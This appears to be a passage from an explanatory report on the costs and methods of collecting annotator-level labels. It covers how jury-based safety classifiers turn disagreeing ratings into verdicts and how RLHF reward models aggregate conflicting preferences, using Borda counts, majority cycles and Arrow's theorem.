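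Choosing the rater added little or no saving where each item had only three or four labels. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the best annotator-centric methods saved 62.5% of labels, compared with 60.1% for ordinary active learning. On a dataset of moral judgments about tweets, ordinary active learning saved more. If the 38% saving from DICES applied to the $100,000 budget, it would be worth about $38,000. But the budget is for ten labels per item, which is far closer to three or four than to the 73 in DICES, so the real saving could be much smaller.

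These were also simulations, in which every rater's answer was already in the dataset. Real raters might be asleep or have left the project when the method picks them. Van der Meer counted labels up to the round that did best on a validation set, but a developer also needs labels for the validation set, and can't tell which round is best without buying labels for some time after it.

Other methods choose the comparison and the rater together. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each rater j a reliability β, so that

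P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

A rater with a β near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. Asking high-β raters first saves money if everyone has the same preferences. But the formula gives each answer only one score, so someone who consistently rejects the majority's choice on some topics gets a low β, much like a careless rater. A developer who followed this rule would stop asking the people whose judgments annotator-level modeling is supposed to preserve.

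### Filling in missing labels

A developer could also predict the missing labels and train on those predictions as if raters had given them. With 20,000 items and 1,000 raters, a full table of labels has 20 million cells, and 200,000 labels fill only 1% of them. Collecting the rest at $0.50 per label would cost $9.9 million.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) estimate a rater group's label for an item that nobody in the group labeled. Their method first estimates the other groups' labels for the item. It then finds items the missing group did label where the other groups' labels follow the same pattern, and averages the missing group's estimated labels for those items. But the researchers switched this step off when they tested the method on real data, to avoid adding noise.

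Suppose group A calls a set of items safe and group B calls 20% of those items unsafe. A method that predicts group B's labels from group A's labels alone will give every new item that group A calls safe a 20% chance of being unsafe for group B. Converting those chances to yes/no labels marks all of these items safe, which erases group B's dissent. Keeping the percentages preserves how often group B dissents, but doesn't show which items it would call unsafe.

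A model that takes the text as input can do better, because it may learn which topics divide the groups, but its predictions still add no new evidence about the raters. PerSPL, which trains on such predictions, scored only about one percentage point higher than Meta Reward Modeling on the same Reddit data. Predicted labels are also unsuitable for a test set, because a model could score well by repeating the errors of the model that made them.

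### Modeling subgroups instead of individuals

NUTMEG estimates one label per group for each item, so that a developer needs less data on each person. It assumes that each group has a single true label for an item, and that each rater has some probability of giving that label and otherwise picks one at random according to personal habit, for example by mostly choosing "safe". It estimates the groups' labels and the raters' reliability together. A rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group counts as reliable, whereas a majority vote would treat them as wrong.

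Ivey and colleagues used 150 simulated raters and 500 yes/no items to test how many labels this takes. The raters answered carelessly 10% of the time on average, and the two groups held different views on 20% of the items. The table shows how often NUTMEG recovered the smaller group's true label.

| Labels per item | Group is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
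| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Because the groups agree on 80% of items, a developer who copied the majority group's true label would be right about the smaller group 80% of the time. For a group that makes up 10% of raters, NUTMEG needs about nine labels per item to exceed that accuracy. With five randomly chosen raters per item, there is a 59% chance that none of them belong to the group.

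For a group that makes up 30% of raters, though, five labels per item give 92% accuracy. On 20,000 items, that costs $50,000 instead of $100,000. For smaller groups, the developer can choose who labels each item instead of assigning raters at random. Random panels need 20 labels per item to include two members of a 10% group on average, which would cost $200,000. Assigning two members to every item costs $20,000 for their labels, plus the cost of the other raters' labels. But if the pool has 1,000 raters, the 100 people in that group would each have to label 400 items.

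The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models on labels from POPQUORN and compared the predictions with labels from raters who weren't in the training data. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels worked better than majority votes or individual labels when the groups were based on age, education or gender, but not race. For offensiveness, using NUTMEG's labels made no significant difference. That fits the evidence that demographics predict an unseen person's labels poorly.

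NUTMEG can also dismiss minority views within a group, as majority voting does across all raters. If one woman sincerely disagrees with most of the other women in the pool, the method treats her dissent as carelessness. Grouping raters by how they label might reduce this problem, but it requires more labels from each person, and Ivey and colleagues did not test it.

### Extra labels for contested items

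A developer who buys ten labels for every item spends much of the budget on items that nearly all raters agree on. The developer could instead buy three labels per item, and seven more only when the first three differ.

Suppose a fifth of the population dissents on 6,000 of the 20,000 items, while everyone agrees on the other 14,000 but mislabels them 5% of the time. A first round of three labels per item costs $30,000. The three raters will split on 48% of the contested items and 14% of the others, about 4,875 items in all. Seven more labels for each of those items cost about $17,000, so the total is about $47,000, compared with $100,000 for ten labels on every item.

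The saving is large, but the developer would miss 3,120 of the 6,000 contested items because the first three raters happened to agree on them. About 2,000 of the items that got extra labels were not contested. If only 10% of the population dissented, the developer would miss 73% of the contested items in the first round.

The rule also makes dissent look more common on the items it selects. If 20% of people would dissent on an item and its first three raters split, an average of 40% of those three labels will be dissents. Adding seven more labels brings the average down to 26%, still above the true 20%. Estimating the dissent rate from only the seven new labels removes this bias. The developer should also buy extra labels for a random sample of the unanimous items to estimate how much disagreement the rule missed. A 5% sample would cost about $2,600.

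A model could select the contested items instead, but van der Meer's results show that this can waste labels. On the datasets with only three or four labels per item, the rule for selecting the items the model was most uncertain about repeatedly selected the same ones. More labels could not settle those items because the raters really disagreed. Capping the number of labels per item would limit the waste.

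Another option is to collect more information from raters who have already read an item. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took only 9% longer to mark the passages they liked and disliked than to choose between two answers. Each marked comparison produced an average of 10.4 training pairs, most of which included an answer rewritten by a language model. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, spoken explanations were more useful than other data for simulating a rater's judgments, but they took about five minutes per item. At Prolific's recommended pay, adding them raises the total cost per item from $0.27 to between $1.58 and $1.74. Explanations may therefore be worth buying for a few contested items, but not for all 20,000.

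### Language models in place of raters

Language models can label very cheaply, but the savings over human labels depend on the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, while human labels cost 8.3 cents each. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, labeling an example cost up to $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with about $0.55 for three crowd labels.

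Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data bought with the same amount of money. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on 2022 crowd costs, and that generating and labeling a synthetic one costs $0.01 to $0.02. They trained three open language models on each kind of data and had another language model judge the answers.

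For general helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every shared budget up to $1,000. Adding more synthetic data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars, while adding more human data kept helping. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human comparisons, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than using the better one alone.

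These results concern the average quality of answers. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test whether the synthetic comparisons preserved minority preferences. That is unlikely, because a single model judged each pair 32 times and the majority judgment became the label.

Language models agree with people less often on subjective questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared new labels with existing human labels. A language model without human guidance matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones. When it was given similar examples that people had labeled, it matched 93% and 84%. New human raters who didn't use language models matched 81% and 76%. The original raters had used language models for help, which may have raised the models' scores.

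Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume in their budgeting advice that a human label costs $0.50 and a guided machine label costs $0.05. At those prices, $30,000 could buy 40,000 human labels and 200,000 machine labels. The machine labels would reproduce the views in the human examples. If those examples carry only merged labels, the minority's views would be missing from the human labels and from five times as many machine labels.

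A developer could preserve the differences between raters by asking a language model to answer as particular raters. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They wrote personas from the published descriptions of the six HS-Brexit raters and eight ConvAbuse raters, and had the model label every text as each persona.

The personas agreed with one another too much. On HS-Brexit, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the human raters and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the individual personas, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Making the model's output more random lowered the personas' agreement, but never to the human level.

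On ConvAbuse, six of the eight personas also matched no human rater. Seven of the eight raters were closest to the same persona, and the eighth was closest to another. On HS-Brexit, a persona described as a male Muslim migrant best matched two raters from the group with a Western background. Models trained on the personas' labels performed worse when Sarumi, Welch and colleagues tested them on human labels.

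Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may imitate people better. The wording of the question may also have been a problem. In a sample prompt for HS-Brexit, the model is asked whether a tweet expresses hate "towards Brexit", while the human raters were looking for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. Giving the model a person's own past labels, as Li and colleagues did in PluriHarms, is more promising than giving it a demographic description, but the developer then has to buy those labels.

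Using several different models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on natural language inference. A model made an error when its answer differed from the majority of 100 human raters. Kohli then calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

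where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two chatbot responses.

The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on the main dataset (72.0% versus 71.8%) and less accurate on the other three. On RewardBench, it scored 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. Developers can't always know in advance which model is best, so a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one. But five judges provided 90% of the nine-judge panel's effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

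Human panels did better by this measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, though this estimate treats raters as interchangeable. Those ten labels cost $5.00 at $0.50 each. Nine labels from a self-hosted model cost about two cents, so a panel of models is still a much cheaper way to estimate what most people would say. With a correlation of 0.391, however, even an unlimited number of these model judges would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes. Effective votes also measure only how well a panel finds the majority's answer, because every minority judgment is counted as an error.

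## How does a safety classifier turn disagreement into one verdict?

A jury of modeled raters produces a list of predicted scores, but a safety classifier has to either allow or block an item. Someone has to choose how to combine the scores and how high the result must be to block the item. Either choice can reverse the verdict, even if every prediction is accurate.

### From twelve scores to a verdict

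In the moderation study that tested jury learning, Gordon and colleagues reached each verdict in six steps:

1. A moderator sets the composition of a 12-seat jury, for example six women and six men.
2. The system fills the seats at random with modeled raters who fit the description, and repeats this until it has 100 juries.
3. The network predicts the score, from 0 to 4, that each juror would give the comment.
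4. The system averages the 12 scores within each jury.
5. It takes the median of the 100 averages.
6. It labels the comment toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic" on the raters' scale.

Suppose one jury's predicted scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.5. The average is 1.2, so this jury finds the comment toxic. But only four of the 12 jurors object to it, if an objection means a score of at least 1. A majority vote would therefore clear the comment, while a rule requiring only four objections would block it.

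Other sets of scores divide the rules differently:

| Predicted scores | Average | Objections | By the mean | By majority | By four objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 scores above | 1.20 | 4 | toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| Seven at 1.1, five at 0.2 | 0.73 | 7 | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Four at 1.3, eight at 0.3 | 0.63 | 4 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| Three at 4.0, nine at 0.1 | 1.08 | 3 | toxic | not toxic | not toxic |

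The mean reflects how strongly people object, so in the last row three jurors outweigh nine. That is reasonable if the comment would badly hurt those three, but less so if they give every comment a 4. Counting objections prevents a few extreme raters from deciding the outcome, but it treats "slightly toxic" and "extremely toxic" as the same vote.

The final verdict is the one most juries reach, because the median across juries is at least 1 roughly when half or more of them average at least 1. Gordon and colleagues chose the median because it limits the effect of badly mispredicting a few jurors. It helps much less with errors that affect most jurors.

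The system also shows how many juries reached each verdict, which is easy to misread. If a large group's scores were spread like the 12 above, about 70% of randomly drawn 12-person juries would find the comment toxic, and about 86% of 48-person juries would, even though only a third of the people object. A developer who shows moderators the share of juries that reached a verdict should also show them the share of jurors who object.

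### What happened when moderators chose the juries

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of Discord or Reddit communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform. Each looked at sample comments and filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analyzed 16 of the juries and excluded two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

Most of the moderators said they wanted a diverse or fair jury, and most gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. Compared with the raters behind the original dataset, who were 74% White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people.

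On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary merged-label classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. The reversals tended to be on more contested comments. Two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments where the juries reversed the decision, and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

The moderators' choices may not explain all of the 13.6%, because the comparison changes both the jury and the model. Jury learning would probably have reversed some decisions even with a jury that matched the dataset's proportions. Running such a jury as a control would separate the two effects. The figure would also be lower on most platforms, because the dataset contains unusually many comments that people disagree about.

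The model predicted the chosen jurors' individual ratings fairly well, with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the merged-label classifier. So when a jury reversed a decision, the new verdict was usually based on better predictions of what those jurors thought.

### How far to trust a verdict near the threshold

On ten-person panels, jury learning has an average error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the merged-label model. An error of 0.27 hardly matters for a comment that scores 3, but it matters a great deal for one that scores 1.1.

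If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an average absolute error of 0.27 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34. The table shows how often the real panel's average would then fall below 1 when the model predicted a toxic verdict.

| Predicted average | Jury learning wrong | Merged-label model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 38% | 42% |
| 1.2 | 28% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 3% |

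The better model helps most at a moderate distance from the threshold. Very close to it, both models do little better than chance.

Adding jurors would not remove all of this error. The average error for a single juror was 0.61, and if jurors' errors were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce it to about 0.19. The measured 0.27 suggests that the model often errs in the same direction for several jurors, perhaps because it misinterprets the comment. With that much shared error, even an unlimited number of jurors would leave an error of about 0.20. Drawing 100 juries doesn't help either, since the shared error affects all of them.

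Newer models may do better than jury learning. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports that its model predicted average ratings at least as well on every dataset tested, did clearly better on chatbot safety, and trained about twice as fast.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

A threshold of 1 is sensible only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Let M be the harm of a miss (allowing an item the jury would block), F the harm of a false alarm (blocking an item the jury would allow), and p the probability that the jury would block the item. Allowing the item has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is therefore better when

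p > F / (F + M).

With a standard deviation of 0.34 for the prediction error, this rule moves the threshold as follows:

| Relative harm | Block when p exceeds | Threshold for the predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is nine times as bad | 10% | 0.57 |
| A miss is twice as bad | 33% | 0.85 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 1.00 |
| A false alarm is three times as bad | 75% | 1.23 |

A developer might use the first row for instructions that could get someone killed, and the last for rude jokes on a comedy forum.

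The same formula applies when the predictions are certain but the jurors disagree. In this case, p is the share of jurors who object, M is the harm to each objector from seeing the item, and F is the loss to each of the other jurors from not seeing it. Deciding by majority vote gives M and F equal weight, while blocking at four objections out of 12 treats M as about twice as large as F. A developer who adopts a majority vote by default has chosen to weight the two harms equally, perhaps without noticing.

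In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. They compared Bluesky's own moderation with AI models given Bluesky's policy. The last two columns of the table convert the published rates to approximate numbers of posts.

| System | Flags that were correct | Unsafe posts caught | Misses | False alarms |
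|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 11 | 35 |

Replacing Bluesky's system with Gemini 3.5 would prevent about 15 misses and cause about 15 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. For GPT-5.6 to be worthwhile, a miss would have to be nearly three times as bad as a false alarm. Both models have higher F1 scores (0.60 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.41 for GPT-5.6) than Bluesky's system (0.22), but F1 doesn't account for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

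The counts are rough because there were only 27 unsafe posts. The benchmark's correct answers also reflect the judgment of very few people, since two of the researchers judged whether each post was unsafe and a third settled their disagreements.

### When to ask a human

A developer can also send uncertain items to a human moderator. If a review costs R and the moderator always decides correctly, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than either automatic decision is expected to, which means that

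R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

For example, if a miss costs $10, a false alarm $2 and a review $0.50, a moderator should see every item for which p is between 5% and 75%. If a review cost $2, as much as a false alarm, no item would be worth reviewing. The range also has to be narrow enough for the available moderators to review everything in it. If 2% of a million daily messages fell inside it and each took a minute, the reviews would take 333 hours a day.

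The formula works best when the model's predictions of what people would think are uncertain, because a moderator can then settle the question. It works less well when the model predicts with confidence that people disagree. The 12 invented scores average 1.2 because eight people see almost nothing wrong with the comment and four are upset by it. Asking one moderator adds a 13th opinion, which in effect replaces the other 12.

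For such items, the developer could ask several real raters from the groups on the jury, or a senior moderator who has the authority to interpret the platform's rules and must record a reason. If all twelve scores were 1.2, the average would be the same, but the developer would need neither because everyone would mildly object. The developer therefore has to look at the spread of the scores as well as their average.

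Sending a human only the items where the predicted ratings are split would still miss some disputes. Models tend to predict dissenting raters less accurately than others, so a jury may look unanimous because the model failed to predict an objection. Reviewing a small random sample of the unanimous verdicts would show how often this happens.

### When a rater could defend either answer

The procedure so far assumes that each rater has one answer in mind, but sometimes a rater finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, for instance because a comment could be an insult or a joke between friends. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that forcing these raters to choose one answer loses information that nobody can recover from their choices.

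Suppose 20% of raters accept only "toxic", 50% accept only "not toxic" and 30% accept either. If the last group splits evenly when it has to choose, 35% of the answers are "toxic". But 50% of raters accept "toxic", so a platform that blocks any comment at least half its raters would accept as toxic should block this one. A comment that 35% of raters firmly call toxic and 65% firmly call not toxic would get the same split of labels.

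Guerdan and colleagues tested how much forced choices affect a developer's pick of a language model to rate other models' outputs. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, picking the model that best matched people's forced choices gave results that were, in the worst case, 31% worse than picking the one that best matched all the answers people would accept. The researchers had real data only for the forced choices, so they simulated which other answers people would have accepted.

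The remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The developer then decides how to count it. If three jurors choose "toxic", five "not toxic" and four "maybe", a majority vote blocks the comment when "maybe" counts as an objection (7 of 12) and allows it otherwise (3 of 12). For existing data with only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that asking about 100 items both with and without the "maybe" option was enough to correct most of the problem.

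### Whoever picks the jury can pick the verdict

Suppose raters in group A would rate a comment 2.3 on average, and raters in group B would rate it 0.4. A jury with three members of A and nine of B averages 0.88 and allows the comment. Giving one of B's seats to A raises the average to 1.03 and blocks the comment, so a developer who wants a particular outcome can look for a jury that produces it.

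Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could deliberately exclude an affected group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that every classifier trained on human labels already has a jury, made up of whoever labeled the data. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that developers should choose openly whose judgments count, because people can challenge an explicit rule more easily than an implicit one. They would give experts more weight on medical questions and give the whole community a say on community norms.

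That is a good reason to prefer an explicit jury, but it doesn't show which jury to choose. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues also point out that researchers have no accepted way to judge a single output except by comparing it with a merged label. The moderator study has the same limitation, so it can show that juries changed decisions but not that they improved them.

Counterfactual juries show how much the choice of jury affected the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system searches for the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. It measures a change by squaring the number of seats each group gains or loses and adding the squares. Moving one seat from group B to group A gives 1 + 1 = 2, and moving two gives 4 + 4 = 8. Taking one seat from each of two groups and giving them to two other groups also moves two seats but gives only 4, so the search favors changes spread across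 groups.

If moving one seat reverses the verdict, the choice of jury probably determined the result, whereas if it takes eight, most plausible juries would have agreed. In the example, the first jury's average is 0.12 below the threshold, less than half the model's typical error of 0.27. Users who are told that moving one more seat would have changed the verdict should therefore also be told that the prediction may be wrong.

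Gordon and colleagues also want companies to disclose the makeup of their juries and let the public try out other juries. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US court case objects that the other side removed jurors for an impermissible reason, such as race. People could then argue about the jury before it rules on their posts.

The threshold, the aggregation rule and any rule that changes the jury by topic can matter as much as the jury's composition, so publishing the composition alone isn't enough. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six extra women replace six other jurors when a tweet contains "#metoo", so whoever writes the keyword list also influences the verdict. A public testing tool would also help people who want to find wording that just passes. A very specific seat description could identify the only rater who fits it, so a company may have to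 describe some seats more broadly than it fills them.

### Can a company hide behind the jury?

Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use jury learning to avoid taking a position on policy, and then blame the jury when users complain. The word "jury" makes this easier because it suggests people who heard the case and argued about it with one another. A modeled juror is a prediction of how a real person would vote, typically based on about 20 of their ratings of other comments. That person never saw the comment in question, can't explain or change the vote, and may not know that a company is counting it.

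The company that deploys the classifier chose the makeup of the jury, the aggregation rule, the threshold and the items that a human reviews. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the company remains accountable for the classifier's decisions. To put this accountability into practice, the company could record those choices with every verdict and name someone who is responsible for them. A user who appeals could then dispute the threshold or the jury, as well as the outcome.

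### Should a written policy decide instead?

Some critics would say that a safety rule shouldn't be based on raters' opinions. They would want a company to write down what it forbids and have raters apply the text, whatever they personally think. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive labeling, and they use the term descriptive labeling when raters give their own judgments, as in jury learning. They consider both legitimate but advise researchers to pick one, because labels collected without a clear choice don't properly represent raters' opinions or consistently follow a rule.

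In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

Telling people to apply a definition didn't change how much they disagreed, but detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. This suggests that much of the disagreement in safety data comes from vague instructions. If a developer has a detailed policy, there may be little disagreement left for annotator-level modeling to learn.

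Developers can now also give the policy directly to a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a developer's policy as input each time they classify a message. *SingGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can output an explanation of which policy categories an item violates, so that an auditor can check the reasoning. Developers can change the policy by editing it, without collecting new labels. They can also publish it, as OpenAI did with the teen-safety policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

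TechInformed reports that OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on large labeled datasets can still do better than these policy-reading models on some complex risks, and that the policy-reading models may be too slow or expensive to run on everything. Not every safety classifier can follow a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that a version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap.

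A written policy also leaves room for disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules made models in general flag far fewer harmless posts. They also gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the same 177 rules. The two models usually agreed, but when they didn't, they tended to cite different rules. For posts that Gemma 4 labeled rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions. A company that picks one of these models is therefore also picking an interpretation of the rules.

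A platform's published policy can also be incomplete. Bluesky, for example, doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues substituted rules from Hive, the service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

The wording of the question matters even when the rule is simple. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four invented codes, including a dress code and a comment policy, each of which banned three features. One group of people said only whether each feature was present in an item, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group saw the code and said whether the item broke it. For each code, each group gave 20 judgments on each of 2,000 items.

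People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they answered questions about features. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for the meal and pet codes, and under 8 points for the clothing and comment codes. Models trained on the answers about features predicted too many violations under all four codes.

The raters behind the jury learning data rated how toxic each comment was, not whether a platform should remove it. If the same pattern holds, a jury of those raters would block some comments its members would have left up. The effect was modest for comments, and a developer can avoid it by asking raters about the decision the classifier will make.

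A company can also combine a policy with a jury. The policy would settle questions that aren't open to a vote, such as whether to allow instructions for making a weapon. The jury would decide whether content fits terms that the policy can't define precisely, such as "demeaning". Raters who apply the policy could still label under persistent IDs. If they keep disagreeing about the same rule, Röttger and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the raters are misapplying the rule or that the company needs to rewrite it.

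## Can one language model be trained on conflicting preferences?

One language model can learn from conflicting preferences, but it can't satisfy all of them with the same response. A safety classifier can predict each juror's score and then combine the scores, so a developer can change the jury or the threshold without retraining. In RLHF, the reward model has to score responses while the language model is learning, so the developer has to decide before training how to combine people's preferences, or else build a model that adapts to each user.

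### How one reward handles a split

Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a subjective question to which 51% of users prefer response A and 49% prefer response B. A model that always gives A disappoints 49% of users every time, while one that gives A 51% of the time and B otherwise disappoints every user about half the time.

An ordinary reward model can't do better, because it fits one average rater and doesn't know who the user is. To measure what this loses, let z be the probability that a particular user prefers A, and let E stand for the average over all users. Then

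E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

The left side is how often users get the response they prefer if the developer knows who each user is before choosing, and the right side is how often they get it if the developer has to choose one response for everybody. In the 51/49 case, if everyone's preference is firm, the left side is 100% and the right side is 51%. If every user is undecided and picks A 51% of the time, both sides are 51%.

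The gain comes entirely from users who lean against the majority. Suppose 20% of users choose the majority's response only 30% of the time. Identifying these users and giving them the other response would raise overall satisfaction by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 8 percentage points. This is an upper limit because it assumes perfect knowledge of each user's z. In the 51/49 case, a model that identifies a user's camp correctly 65% of the time would satisfy 65% of users.

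### Why ordinary training resembles a Borda count

With three or more responses, the winner can also depend on which responses people compared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count when it lacks information that influenced people's choices, such as who made them. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. For a reward model, this is a response's average win rate against the alternatives.

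Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted total wins against all opponents match its actual wins. A response with more total wins therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

For example, suppose three groups of users would value three responses to a prompt as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

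| Response | Group 1 (55%) | Group 2 (25%) | Group 3 (20%) | Weighted mean | Worst-off group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Most people's first choice is response A, response B has the highest weighted mean, and the worst-off group does best under response C. These values are already exact, so modeling each rater more accurately would not determine which response to train toward.

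Ordinary RLHF uses only the comparisons. A beats B by 55% to 45% and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 80% to 20%. The average win rates are 55% for A, 62.5% for B and 32.5% for C, so the reward model scores B highest. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives B a score 0.21 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 55% of people prefer B to A, when 55% actually prefer A to B. A would have scored higher than B if the developer had left C out of the comparisons.

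B also has the highest weighted mean, but an ordinary reward model won't always rank the option with the highest mean first, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer worse by 0.05 for the 80% of users with high incomes and better by 0.8 for the other 20%. The answer that mentions it is then better by 0.12 on average, but loses 80% of the comparisons.

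No method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Preference learning still ranks responses by their true averages if differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible for careless mistakes, but not for differences over information that one group badly needs. Ratings on a scale would capture more about how strongly people feel, though raters use scales differently.

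A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, suppose 30% of all raters, a little over half of group 1, falsely say they prefer C to B. B's average win rate falls to 47.5%, C's rises to 47.5%, and A wins with 55%. The tactic is risky because C would win if everyone in group 1 used it. Paid raters probably know too little about the other responses and raters to try this, but an organized group of users could.

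*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favorable result that when only one person labels each comparison, RLHF selects the response that beats every other one head to head, if such a response exists. But the recorded majority for each pair is then just one rater's choice, so this result offers little assurance that the model follows most people.

### When majority preferences form a cycle

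Sometimes, for every response a model could give, there is another that most people prefer. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles like this are what prevents a reward model from representing a group's preferences. Ordinary training still produces scores, and here it favors B because B has the highest average win rate (55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C), although 65% of people prefer A to B.

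It is unclear how common cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that they become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a very large group ranks three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is only about 9%. The chance approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, and a language model can write a huge number for one prompt. Real rankings are far from random, though, so neither figure shows how often cycles occur in practice.

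*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes handling a cycle by picking responses at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat by majority vote on average. For this cycle, the model would give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. But when one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so in the earlier example the model would always give A, which group 3 values at zero.

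Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a cleverer voting rule can't remove all these problems. With three or more responses, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent order for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one response to another, so does the group ranking.
- The group's order of two responses depends only on how people rank those two.
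- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count violates the third condition, which is why removing C from the comparisons changed the order of A and B. A developer who needs only one winning response faces a similar problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that choose a single winner.

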